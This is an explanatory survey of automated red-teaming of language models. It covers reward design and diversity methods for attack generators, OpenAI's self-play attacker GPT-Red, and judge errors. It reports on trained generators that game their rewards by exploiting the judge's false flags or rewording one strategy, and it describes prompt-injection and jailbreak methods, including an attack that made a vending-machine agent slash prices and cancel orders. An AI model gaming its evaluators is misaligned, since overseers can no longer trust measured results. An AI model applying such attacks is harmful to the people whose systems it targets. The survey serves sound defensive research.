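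The reward in the 2022 experiment was graded too. Graded rewards seem sensible, but Liu and colleagues didn't compare them with yes-or-no rewards, so the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for easier targets. Partial credit also risks training a generator to become very good at eliciting half-answers that never turn into violations.

Another kind of graded score works even when the target never misbehaves. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) takes violating replies from a second model that breaks the rule more readily, then calculates how likely the target is to give the same replies. The reward is λ*S* + log *P*(target) − log *P*(second model), where *S* scores how well the reply shows the behaviour, λ is a weight, and each *P* is the probability that the named model would write that reply.

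Suppose a new prompt raises the target's probability of giving a particular violating reply from one in a million to one in ten thousand. A hundred calls with either the old or the new prompt would probably show no violation, but the log *P*(target) term rises by 4.6, so the generator is rewarded for the improvement. In a talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of the research lab Transluce describes the technique as a way to get a smoother reward for very rare behaviours. The technique requires access to the target's probabilities, which the model's maker has but an outside customer usually doesn't.

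A developer may also be able to start with a generator that someone has already trained. Yin and colleagues trained one against Terra, then tried it on GPT-6-Luna, which it had never attacked. It succeeded in 21.4% of single attempts, while the untrained generator never did. Against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 it succeeded in 14.2% of attempts, and further training on that model raised the figure to 61.9%. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in its family, it succeeded in only 2.9%. Training against Terra had started from a lower rate, 1.9%, but the researchers couldn't afford to train against Sol to see how far the rate would rise.

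## How can a search be kept from finding the same failure over and over?

A generator rewarded only for success will tend to repeat whatever works. Messages to the online shop that mentioned an earlier agreement with staff drew a refund promise 10% of the time, compared with 0.5% for unguided messages. If the generator earns a point per promise, another message about an agreement earns 20 times as much on average as one that tries a new idea. The hundredth such message earns as much as the first, so exploring never becomes the better choice.

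The drift penalty from the previous section gives only limited protection against repetition. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the best possible generator under such a penalty. This generator writes each prompt with a probability proportional to *p*₀ × e^(*r*/β), where *p*₀ is the prompt's probability under the starting model, *r* is its average reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two equally natural prompts succeed 90% and 80% of the time. With β = 0.02, the generator writes the first about 148 times as often as the second. With β = 1, it writes them almost equally often, but a prompt that always succeeds is then only 2.7 times as likely as an equally natural one that never does.

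Training can narrow the range of prompts a generator produces, even when many prompts work about equally well. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a common result in several fields. Presumably the options that happen to come up early get the most reinforcement.

A generator's prompts may become less varied only late in training. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a generator in three runs, rewarding only success and retraining the target to refuse the prompts that worked. At regular points, the generator wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful goals, and Tava measured how far apart in meaning the eight were. By the end, this distance had fallen to 61–63% of its starting value, while the success rate against the original target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. But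 in two of the runs the distance had first risen, to 1.4 and 1.7 times its starting value, so an early check would have suggested that training was increasing variety. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, so the final figures may slightly overstate the drop.

### What repetition costs

Suppose the shop's assistant has 50 weaknesses, and each leads to 10 unwanted promises a month. One method finds 1,000 violations of 3 kinds, and another finds 200 violations of 40 kinds. An employee reads every violation, at $4 each, and the developer then fixes every kind found.

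| | 1,000 violations of 3 kinds | 200 violations of 40 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reading | $4,000 | $800 |
| Cost of reading per kind | $1,333 | $20 |
| Unwanted promises prevented per month | 30 | 400 |

The second method is much more useful here, although it found a fifth as many violations. That would change if one of the first method's three kinds caused most of the promises and the second method missed it. Five examples of a kind may also be too few to retrain the assistant, but a developer who knows about a weakness can easily ask a generator for more examples of it.

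### How to measure variety

The simplest way to measure repetition is by word overlap. A common version, self-BLEU, measures how many short sequences of words in each prompt also appear in the others. It misses prompts that repeat the same idea in different words. For example, "Anna in your office agreed to refund me" and "one of your staff said I'd get my money back" exploit the same weakness but have almost no words in common.

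Embedding distance, usually 1 minus the similarity between two prompts' embeddings, handles paraphrases better, but it also depends on the prompts' subjects. A message about a kettle and one about a coat may be far apart even if both mention an agreement with staff. *CoFiBreak* (2026) identifies this problem in tests with harmful requests, where distance partly reflects what the prompts ask for rather than how they get it.

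Another problem is that averaging the distances can give a set with two kinds of prompts a higher score than a set with ten. If half the prompts are of one kind and half of another, with a distance of 1 between the kinds and 0 within them, the average is 0.5. Ten equally common kinds at a distance of 0.5 from one another average only 0.45.

A developer can instead count the groups that the violations fall into, using named categories or clusters of similar embeddings. Categories can be too broad, and the number of clusters depends on how similar two prompts must be to share one. The count also grows with the number of violations. If violations fall evenly into 40 kinds, a random sample of 50 violations covers about 29 kinds on average, while a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly cover all 40.

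Comparisons of variety should use equal numbers of violations, as Sorokin and colleagues did. They should also leave out prompts that drew no violations, since a generator can easily produce varied prompts that don't work.

### A bonus for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, made repetition less profitable by changing the reward. Their generator maximises

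*R* − β*D* − λ₁ log π(*x*) − λ₂*O*(*x*) − λ₃*S*(*x*)

where *R* is the judge's score for the reply and *D* is the drift from the starting model. The third term rewards randomness, because −log π(*x*) is large when the generator had a low probability π(*x*) of writing prompt *x*. *O* measures the word overlap with all the prompts written so far in training, and *S* measures the similarity of their embeddings. The λs are weights.

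As a simplified example, suppose the reward is a prompt's success rate minus its average similarity to earlier prompts. A familiar prompt with a 90% success rate and a similarity of 0.95 scores −0.05. A new prompt with a 40% success rate and a similarity of 0.3 scores 0.1, so the generator now earns a higher reward by switching to the new one.

The researchers tested this on three small models without much safety training. On GPT-2, the method drew about as many toxic replies as ordinary reinforcement learning, and its prompts were more varied in wording and meaning. On the other two models, which had learned to follow instructions, it also drew more toxic replies. Adding randomness by raising the temperature did little for variety, and much less than the novelty bonuses did.

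They also report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2 7B, a model with safety training. This result is doubtful, because a classifier judged the replies and the published examples look like false alarms. In one, the model says that college football is not a real activity. In another, which the classifier rated 94% likely to be toxic, it tells the user that a language model can't become a doctor.

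Later studies had mixed results with this method. When Lee, Kim and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 7B with a different judge, it found no violations (*Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, 2024). Yun and colleagues tested it on the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and measured an average yield of 67% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47 points. Those figures would fit two runs in which nearly every prompt worked and one in which none did.

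Padmakumar and colleagues tried a simpler bonus for prompts that differed from a fixed reference set. The bonus slightly lowered the success rate on the goals used in training but raised it on new goals. With some settings, training failed completely once they added the bonus. A developer who uses a novelty bonus should probably plan for several runs.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues used a GFlowNet (generative flow network), a training method that aims to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If only three prompts existed, with rewards of 5, 4 and 1, ordinary reinforcement learning would lead to a model that almost always produced the first, while a perfectly trained GFlowNet would produce them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time.

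The reward here is *R*(*x*) = e^(*s*/β) × *p*₀(*x*)^(1/γ). In this formula, *s* is the average logarithm of the probability that the judge assigns to a violation, and *p*₀(*x*) is the prompt's probability under the starting model, which keeps the prompts natural. The constants β and γ set the balance. Training minimises

(log *Z* + log *p*(*x*) − log *R*(*x*))²

where *p*(*x*) is the generator's current probability of writing the prompt and *Z* is a learned estimate of the total reward of all prompts. The expression is zero when *p*(*x*) = *R*(*x*)/*Z*. If the generator writes a successful prompt more often than that, training makes the prompt less likely, even though it works.

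This didn't work well on its own against models with safety training, perhaps because so few prompts earned a high reward. The researchers therefore added a second stage. They collected the successful, natural-sounding prompts from the first stage and trained a fresh copy of the generator to imitate them. The table shows yields, as judged by Llama Guard, for generators trained against the two-billion-parameter Gemma model. The last column shows yields when the same prompts were sent to another model.

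| Method | Yield on Gemma 2B | Yield on Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the generator's instructions | 18.3% | 8.5% |
| Reinforcement learning for success | 98.5% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% | 6.2% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% | 30.0% |

The generator trained only for success wrote almost identical prompts, which failed on nine of the ten other models. The two-stage GFlowNet's prompts had yields between 23% and 77% on those models. Trying prompts on other models is a useful check on variety because it doesn't depend on embeddings, although a single prompt that works on every model would also pass.

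The paper also shows that a diversity score can mislead. When the target was Llama 2 7B, prompts from the generator with a novelty bonus had an average embedding distance of 0.85, against 0.68 for the GFlowNet's prompts. But none of the more varied prompts worked, while the GFlowNet's yield was 63%.

A team including researchers at the Turkish telecoms company Turkcell has since applied the method to test prompts in English and Turkish (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, 2026).

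### One slot for each kind

A search can also prevent repetition by limiting how many prompts of each kind it keeps. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used a grid of 10 harm categories and 10 prompt styles, with one prompt in each of the 100 cells. The method adapts MAP-Elites, an older search algorithm that *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes step by step.

For the shop, the rows might be reasons for complaining and the columns tones of voice. The search picks a stored message at random, say a polite one about a late parcel, and a cell for the new message, say angry complaints about a wrong size. It favours cells whose current messages are poor at causing failures. A language model rewrites the stored message to fit the chosen cell, and the search discards the result if its wording is too close to the original. Otherwise the target answers the new message, and a judge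 compares that answer with the one drawn by the cell's current message. The cell keeps whichever message drew the worse answer.

A successful idea can therefore spread to other cells but can't replace everything else. Samvelyan and colleagues found that this method worked better than either writing each prompt from scratch or improving each cell separately.

After 2,000 steps, the search had 100 stored prompts, and GPT-4 judged that about 92% of them drew unsafe replies from Llama 2 7B. That percentage covers only the stored prompts, not every prompt the search tested. If each step tested at most one new prompt, the search kept about 92 violations from 2,000 tests, a yield of 4.6%. The actual yield was probably higher because the search also replaced some violations along the way.

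A full grid can still contain fewer than 100 kinds of violation. When the researchers removed the check for similar wording, the success rate rose to 99%, but word overlap rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because near-copies filled many cells. The grid also covers only the features somebody thought to include. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) instead groups prompts with compatible text during the search. This removes the need for a grid, but prompts with similar text may not exploit the same weakness.

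### Choosing the goals first

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, divided the work at OpenAI into two stages. A language model first wrote thousands of goals, each with a criterion for success. For example, the goal might be to make the target urge the user to exercise every day, and the criterion would be whether the reply did so. The researchers then trained a generator to write prompts for these goals, with several attempts at each. They multiplied four scores to get the reward:

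success × similarity to an example for the goal × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

Because the scores are multiplied, a high score on one term can't easily make up for a very low score on another. A prompt that scores 0.9 for success and 0.05 for difference gets 0.045 from those two terms, while one that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.25. The similarity score applies only to the first attempt at a goal. Later attempts get the difference score instead, which is 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. In one version, the researchers removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal before computing similarity, so the difference score mostly measured style.

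The target was GPT-4 Turbo. For harmful requests, OpenAI's moderation classifier decided which prompts had succeeded.

| Method | Success rate per prompt | Average embedding distance | Distance in style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning for success | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, no difference score | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
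| Separate goals, with difference score | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Separate goals, with difference in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The new methods kept most of the success rate and produced more varied prompts than either of the other trained generators. The researchers also thought the prompts generated with the novelty bonus looked more alike than their scores suggested.

However, only 3% of prompts from the versions with a difference score achieved the assigned goal, although around 80% drew a response that the classifier flagged. The classifier's score made up half of the success reward, and that half was apparently easier to earn. The varied list of goals therefore helped less here than the success rates suggest.

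The evidence from prompt injection is better, because the goal's own criterion was the only measure of success. The untrained generator succeeded with 2% of its prompts, and the trained versions succeeded with 32% to 42%. The trained versions lost little variety, with an average distance between prompts of 0.20 to 0.21, compared with 0.23 for the untrained generator. A developer who wants a generator to pursue many different goals should avoid adding a general reward that it can earn without pursuing them.

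### Removing weaknesses as the search finds them

In 2025, Yun and colleagues changed the target model instead of adding to the reward. They trained a GFlowNet generator, collected its successful prompts and trained the target to refuse them. Those prompts stopped earning rewards, so a new generator, starting from scratch, had to find different ones. After several rounds, the researchers trained a final generator on the successful prompts from every round. The extra retraining added only about 6% to the running time, and both methods in the comparison had the same number of scored prompts.

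When the target was the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ordinary GFlowNet's published examples were all about privacy, mainly finding out where somebody lives. Their embedding distances were still fairly high, so Yun and colleagues propose a distance that is 0 for two prompts in the same category of harm and 1 otherwise. Its average is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts belong to different categories.

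The new method reached 6 of the judge's 11 categories, but that count depends on the judge's labels being correct. One published example is a request for the usual treatment for tetanus, which the judge labelled as specialised advice. An ordinary answer to a medical question is a weak example of a new danger.

A better test compared two copies of the target, each trained to refuse one method's prompts. The new method's prompts still worked 31% of the time on the copy trained against the ordinary GFlowNet, while the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts worked 0.07% of the time on the copy trained against the new method. The paper presents this as an improvement of more than 400 times, but the two figures come from different targets and don't measure a change in yield. On the original targets, the yield fell from 97% with the ordinary GFlowNet to 89% with the new method, averaged over four models. This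 seems a good trade for a developer who plans to retrain the target anyway. An outside tester who can't retrain the target can't use the method directly.

### Yield, variety and realism

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) treats these as competing objectives. Gemma 3 27B generated 20,000 prompts for each of 14 safety policies to test Llama 3.1 8B. A prompt counted as successful only if the judge flagged all five replies to it.

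They measured coverage as the number of policies with a success rate above 10%. For diversity, they counted the topic clusters among up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy and averaged the counts. For realism, they trained a small language model on real users' prompts and used its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. The realism score is the perplexity of real prompts divided by that of generated ones. If real prompts had a perplexity of 20 and generated ones 40, realism would be 0.5.

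| Generator | Success rate | Policies covered | Topics | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.1% | 9 of 14 | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained for success | 56.2% | 13 of 14 | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained for success, similar examples removed | 52.5% | 12 of 14 | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained for success and realism | 50.9% | 12 of 14 | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained for all three | 48.4% | 12 of 14 | 321 | 0.506 |

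Training for success alone raised the success rate and coverage but reduced variety and realism. To restore variety, the researchers took 5,000 successful prompts per policy and repeatedly deleted one of the two most similar until 2,000 were left. Training on that set nearly doubled the number of topics and lowered the success rate by less than 4 percentage points. This required no change to the reward. To improve realism, they added pairs of successful prompts and trained the generator to prefer the more natural prompt in each pair.

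The comparison with the untrained generator may be slightly unfair, because it may have had fewer violations to spread across topics on some policies. At 20,000 prompts per policy, a success rate below 5% gives fewer than 1,000 violations, and the untrained generator may have fallen below that rate on those policies. The comparison between the trained versions is safer because their success rates were more similar. The number of topics depends on the clustering threshold, but the version trained without similar examples covered more topics than the one trained only for success at every threshold tried.

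These methods may work less well on current models than results on older ones suggest. In a separate test with a public list of harmful goals, the untrained generator reached 99.5% of the goals on GPT-4o, counting a goal as reached if any of 30 prompts worked. On GPT-5, it reached 14% and 23% at the two lowest reasoning settings. It reached none at the medium setting, apparently because OpenAI's service rejected most of the prompts before the model could answer.

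### Rewarding new strategies

Work from later in 2026 tries to reward different ways of causing a violation, rather than different words or topics. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of prompt injection, found that generators can earn diversity bonuses by rewording a few strategies. Its method keeps a collection of successful strategies and gives extra reward to a successful prompt that the collection doesn't cover. Successful prompts then join the collection, so the generator can't keep earning the bonus with the same idea.

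*CoFiBreak* uses a language model to sort strategies into a fixed list and rewards the generator for covering more of it. On recent leading models it found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the best earlier method. Sorting and scoring cost only about $24 per training run, but new strategies can't be added to the list during training.

*Peer Pressure* (2026) trains groups of attackers and defenders for code security. Removing the diversity reward and the rule for evicting group members reduced the number of strategies covered from 5.4 to 3.2 out of six. The main performance score fell by only 1.2 points, so a developer watching only that score could easily have missed the loss.

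## How much does an attacker gain by questioning the model before it commits to a prompt?

Most trained generators write a prompt in one go. Training has made successful prompts more likely, but the generator can't try out a draft and improve it. By contrast, GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, sends drafts to the target, reads the replies and then submits a final version. In OpenAI's main test, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

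GPT-Red has three advantages over a simple generator: it started as a very capable model, it can question the target, and OpenAI trained it for the task. A developer can have the first two without the special training, so it matters how much each one adds.

### Independent and successive tries

Suppose the shop's generator may send 20 messages to get one refund promise. It can write all 20 independently, or it can read each reply before writing the next message. If the *i*-th message has a probability *p*ᵢ of drawing a promise, the chance of at least one promise in *N* tries is

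1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*_N)

*p*ᵢ stays the same for independent messages, say at 2%, but rises if the generator learns from the replies. In the table, the assumed rise is half a percentage point with every reply.

| Messages sent | At least one promise, independent tries | At least one promise, successive tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 14% |
| 10 | 18% | 35% |
| 20 | 33% | 76% |

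Reading the model's replies makes little difference when the attacker has five messages, but more than doubles the chance of success with 20. Building on earlier replies can also do worse than sending 20 unrelated messages, for example if the generator treats a polite refusal as progress and spends the other 19 messages on the same failing idea.

OpenAI compared successive tries with independent ones on tasks from Guo and colleagues, in which the generator tries to make the target break a higher-ranking instruction. The generator was an internal model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and its weights stayed fixed. The target was a GPT-5 series model. OpenAI measured the attack success rate as the share of tasks in which at least one try worked. The rate rose with the number of calls for both approaches, but successive tries did better than the same number of independent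 ones, especially with many calls.

The advantage per dollar is probably smaller, because rereading earlier drafts and replies uses more tokens per call.

The generator also gets more information than a customer would. OpenAI's tool can return every step the target took, a judge's feedback and the probabilities of the target's words. An outside tester who sees only the final replies would probably gain less from the same number of questions.

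Questions can also help the generator choose a reliable prompt. In one published example, GPT-Red wrote a short program that sent five versions of a prompt to the target, five times each. Four versions drew a violation every time and the fifth did so only once, so GPT-Red submitted one of the four.

### What the model, the questions and the training add

OpenAI separated the three advantages using scenarios from the 2025 prompt injection competition. It kept the tasks and harmful goals but replaced the human-written prompts with new ones that models wrote against GPT-5.1.

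GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single prompt and couldn't question the target. That is already useful to a developer. But the comparison includes no weaker model, so it doesn't show how much the result depends on using a strong one.

GPT-5.5's success rate rose significantly when it could question GPT-5.1 before committing to a prompt. The generator, target and scenarios were the same, so the gain came from the questioning.

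GPT-Red had the highest success rate, at 84% of scenarios (not of calls, so this isn't a yield). OpenAI trained it from GPT-5.5's weights, so the remaining difference between the two comes from training. Part of that difference is that GPT-Red tends to ask more questions. But it also did better than GPT-5.5 with the same number of questions, so training improved its use of the answers too. Dylan Hunn, one of the researchers who created GPT-Red, says in MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) that it is much better than a human tester at working out exactly which version of an attack works best.

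A second test used ten tasks in which the generator had to get a coding agent to leak data. The agent was OpenAI's Codex, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. The two generators, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, worked under the same conditions. Each could choose which task to attack next and apply what it had learned on one task to the others. They made similar progress per token on the easier tasks. GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress on the harder ones, while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

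Ten tasks with three runs per generator is a small test, but the result is plausible. The shop's developer could therefore start with an ordinary model that can question the assistant, and look for a trained generator only when that model stops finding violations. Most companies could not train one on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning for its recent main models, and it does not share GPT-Red. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, says that GPT-Red works too well to release.

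The generator can put its questions to a simulation of the system it will attack. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. GPT-Red got a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then attacked the real agent and reached all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI says the simulation closely matched the real system. A developer can always provide such a simulation of its own application, but an outside attacker may have to guess how the application works.

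### How self-play trains both sides

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which the generator and its targets train at the same time. One round works as follows:

1. The training program picks a target and a task for it, such as answering a question from a user's emails. It also picks a harmful goal and the place where GPT-Red may write, such as the body of one email.
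2. GPT-Red writes a draft, tries it on the target, revises it and submits a final version. The trial calls don't count towards the result.
3. Programs and model judges check that the final prompt follows the rules of the exercise. An invalid prompt earns GPT-Red nothing.
4. The target carries out its task with the final prompt in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the target does what the harmful goal requires. The target earns one if it resists and also completes the user's task.
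5. The training algorithm updates both models, and the next round begins.

The check in step 3 prevents GPT-Red from winning by changing something a real outsider couldn't, such as the target's own trusted instructions. On content-policy tasks, the check also rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation, because the target would add nothing new.

The target must finish its task in step 4 because otherwise it could earn full rewards by refusing everything. If it ignores the malicious prompt but gets the user's question wrong, neither side succeeds.

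Yin and colleagues had to find a suitable series of easier targets before their generator could learn to beat harder ones. Self-play can supply such a series automatically, because the target starts out weaker and improves along with the generator. OpenAI saw this in a controlled run, where the generator's success rate rose as it found a strategy, fell when the target learned to resist that strategy, and recovered once the generator found another. Even with self-play, the generator needs a few successes at the start.

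The target models benefit too. OpenAI trained copies of a small GPT-5 model against three kinds of generator: a fixed one, a fixed one that could ask questions, and one that trained by self-play. Training against the self-play generator made the model robust fastest and left it the most robust.

### A precursor with one model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had already tried self-play on a smaller scale. In their method, Self-RedTeam, a single model takes turns as generator and target. It first rewrites a request to make its purpose less obvious, then answers the rewritten request. A judge scores the exchange, and one role loses the safety points that the other gains. Some original requests are harmless, and the target loses points for refusing them.

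Self-RedTeam's prompts were 21.8% more varied, measured with embeddings, than those of a generator trained against a fixed target. The fixed-target generator's prompts were varied at first but converged on a few patterns, even when the original requests were about different things. Self-RedTeam's generator couldn't question the target before committing to a prompt, so something else must explain the extra variety, most likely the changing target. But it could plan in private before writing, which raised variety by 45.3% compared with writing the prompt directly.

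Liu and colleagues also prove that if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the target answers every prompt safely. The target can always score at least 0 by refusing. If some prompt led to a negative score, the generator would switch to that prompt, so the game wouldn't be at an equilibrium. The proof is a good reason to try self-play, but it doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. Also, "safely" means only that the judge rates the answer as safe.

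### Why one target wasn't enough

When OpenAI first tried self-play with a single target, the generator often repeated a narrow class of attacks, even though the target changed during training. Adding many targets, each robust to different attacks, worked better.

Suppose prompt A draws a violation from the first of two targets 90% of the time and never works on the second, while prompt B never works on the first but draws a violation from the second 60% of the time. A generator that faces only the first target should always write A. If it faces both equally often and always writes A, it succeeds 45% of the time. If it first asks a question that reveals which target it is facing, it can choose the right prompt and succeed 75% of the time. Training against several targets therefore rewards the generator both for being able to write more than one kind of attack and for asking useful questions.

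In an early training run, OpenAI had GPT-Red attack nine fixed targets, then tried the successful prompts for each target on the other eight. The prompts often failed on the other targets, which suggests that GPT-Red had adapted them to particular targets. Such failures can also be a sign of overfitting, as they were for the repetitive generator that Lee and colleagues trained against Gemma, but GPT-Red could find a successful prompt for each of the nine targets.

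OpenAI also tried training only the generator. It became good at attacking the target it had trained against but did worse against others, and its attacks were more likely to become repetitive. With self-play, later versions of the generator did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the target, including old ones.

*Agent Against Agent* (2026) likewise describes poor transfer to new targets as a general weakness of trained generators, and credits GPT-Red's varied targets with reducing it. The paper's own method stores lessons in a library of strategies instead of a generator's weights, and updates the library with experience from different tasks and targets. This may suit a developer who can't afford to train a generator.

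### The same attacker against a newer target

GPT-Red's success rate depends on the target as much as on GPT-Red. After OpenAI used GPT-Red's prompts to train GPT-5.6, it ran GPT-Red against that model in the competition's scenarios, and the success rate was below 4%.

That figure isn't directly comparable with the 84% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model, divides the number of successes by the number of calls to the target, while the 84% is a share of scenarios. If every call had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker making 50 calls per scenario would succeed in 85% of scenarios. OpenAI applied the per-attempt measure to each model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, and the rate fell with every release, which is better evidence of an improvement.

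TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) lists the rates for the three GPT-5.6 models when the malicious text came from a tool or document: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol's rate was about 0.05% when the text came directly from the user.

Surprisingly, the generators that Yin and colleagues trained had the most success against Luna and the least against Sol, while GPT-Red had slightly more success against Sol than against Luna. The tests used different tasks and measures, and the gaps in OpenAI's results are small, so this difference may not mean much. But a developer who ranks models by how well they resist one generator could get a different ranking with another generator.

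The choice of prompts matters too. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's prompts and kept the stronger half for testing. It also excluded some kinds of task from training. On these harder tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

A persistent attacker can succeed many times even with a success rate of a few percent, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out. At 3.77%, 1,000 attempts would produce about 38 successes on average. OpenAI ran its tests without the additional safeguards it adds to deployed models, so a real attacker should succeed less often.

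The next generation of targets did better again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's success rate per call on malicious text in tools and documents fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenth of the earlier rate.

An outside test found a smaller improvement. Gray Swan tested both models with 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions in early 2026, and estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The rate was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, slightly less than a third as high. The two tests use different measures, but if every attempt had the same chance of success, Gray Swan's rates would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, still a much smaller drop than the drop measured with GPT-Red. One likely reason is that OpenAI had trained Astra to resist the kind of attacks GPT-Red produces.

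The outside test also shows why testers need new attacks. None of the human attacks from late 2025 worked on GPT-5.6, but some from the following months did.

### What GPT-Red may miss

OpenAI cautions that people may still think of attacks that GPT-Red would miss. GPT-Red discovered at least one class of attack that was new to OpenAI's researchers, but an outside team independently discovered the same class at around the same time.

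OpenAI also gave GPT-Red less training on multi-turn attacks, image-based attacks, and attempts to get forbidden content. The first GPT-5.6 results fit this pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted prompt injection much better than earlier models, but it did only about as well as GPT-5.5 in a test where attackers sought harmful help over several turns. OpenAI called the results of that test provisional because it was still changing the test. For forbidden content, OpenAI ran a separate automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 GPU hours.

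Astra did improve on the multi-turn test. The attackers in that test were quite different from the ones OpenAI had used in training, so the improvement probably isn't just from Astra learning to recognise familiar attacks.

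## Are the violations real, and are the reported gains comparable?

The reported gains from guided search, training and self-play are mostly differences between two success rates. Such a difference can be misleading if the search exploited the judge's mistakes, if the two rates measure different things, or if nobody would send the prompts.

### How a search can exploit the judge

Suppose the shop's assistant breaks its refund rule in 0.5% of replies, and the judge catches every violation but wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. Out of 10,000 replies, the judge flags the 50 violations and about 100 harmless replies, so only about a third of the flagged replies are real violations.

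The developer now runs a search that favours whatever the judge flags, including harmless replies such as long quotations from the refund policy. The table shows three possible outcomes, again for 10,000 replies.

| Outcome | Real violations | Harmless replies wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged replies that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 50 | 100 (1%) | 150 | 33% |
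| Search finds only real weaknesses | 500 | 95 (1%) | 595 | 84% |
| Search finds real weaknesses and judge errors | 500 | 1,900 (20%) | 2,400 | 21% |
| Search finds only judge errors | 50 | 1,990 (20%) | 2,040 | 2.5% |

If the search finds only judge errors, the yield measured by the judge still rises almost 14-fold, even though the assistant breaks its rule no more often than before. The judge's 99% accuracy on ordinary harmless replies does not rule this out, because the search moves towards replies on which the judge is less accurate.

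*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) describes a case with similar starting numbers, in which researchers trained a generator to draw toxic text from GPT-2-xl, an older model. Less than 1% of the model's ordinary sentences were toxic. The judge correctly labeled more than 99% of harmless sentences and 76% of toxic ones. If exactly 1% of sentences were toxic and the judge correctly labeled exactly 99% of harmless ones, about 43% of the sentences it flagged would be toxic.

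Some judge errors are crude. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o judged whether answers were correct, it accepted answers consisting only of punctuation up to 35% of the time. That test wasn't about safety, but Chouldechova and colleagues mention a judge of harmful content that flagged replies containing only an end-of-text marker.

### What people found in the flagged replies

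The most direct evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, both directly and through four automated attacks. A judge called StrongREJECT flagged replies as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counted as harmful.

Of these, 1,437, or 22%, were harmful by this standard. The paper reports 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless, but its counts show that these percentages are reversed. The raters judged whether the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't have worked, so a stricter standard would have confirmed fewer.

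One of the attacks, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and succeeds if the judge flags any reply. If a judge wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000, 10,000 refusals produce about ten flags. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flags that were correct.

That correction may be too harsh when a request has many flagged replies, because only one of them has to be a real violation. If each flag had an independent 22% chance of being correct, ten flags would include at least one real violation 92% of the time. Errors on the same request probably aren't independent, so the true figure should be lower. Still, the researchers sensibly recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

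Their claim that judges perform only slightly better than a coin flip needs qualifying. They tested four other judges on a balanced subset of the labelled replies, and accuracy was often close to 50%. But StrongREJECT had already flagged every reply in that subset, so it had misjudged all the harmless ones. The test therefore shows that a second judge often can't tell which of the first judge's flags are correct, but not that judges are useless on ordinary output.

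### Getting a reliable count

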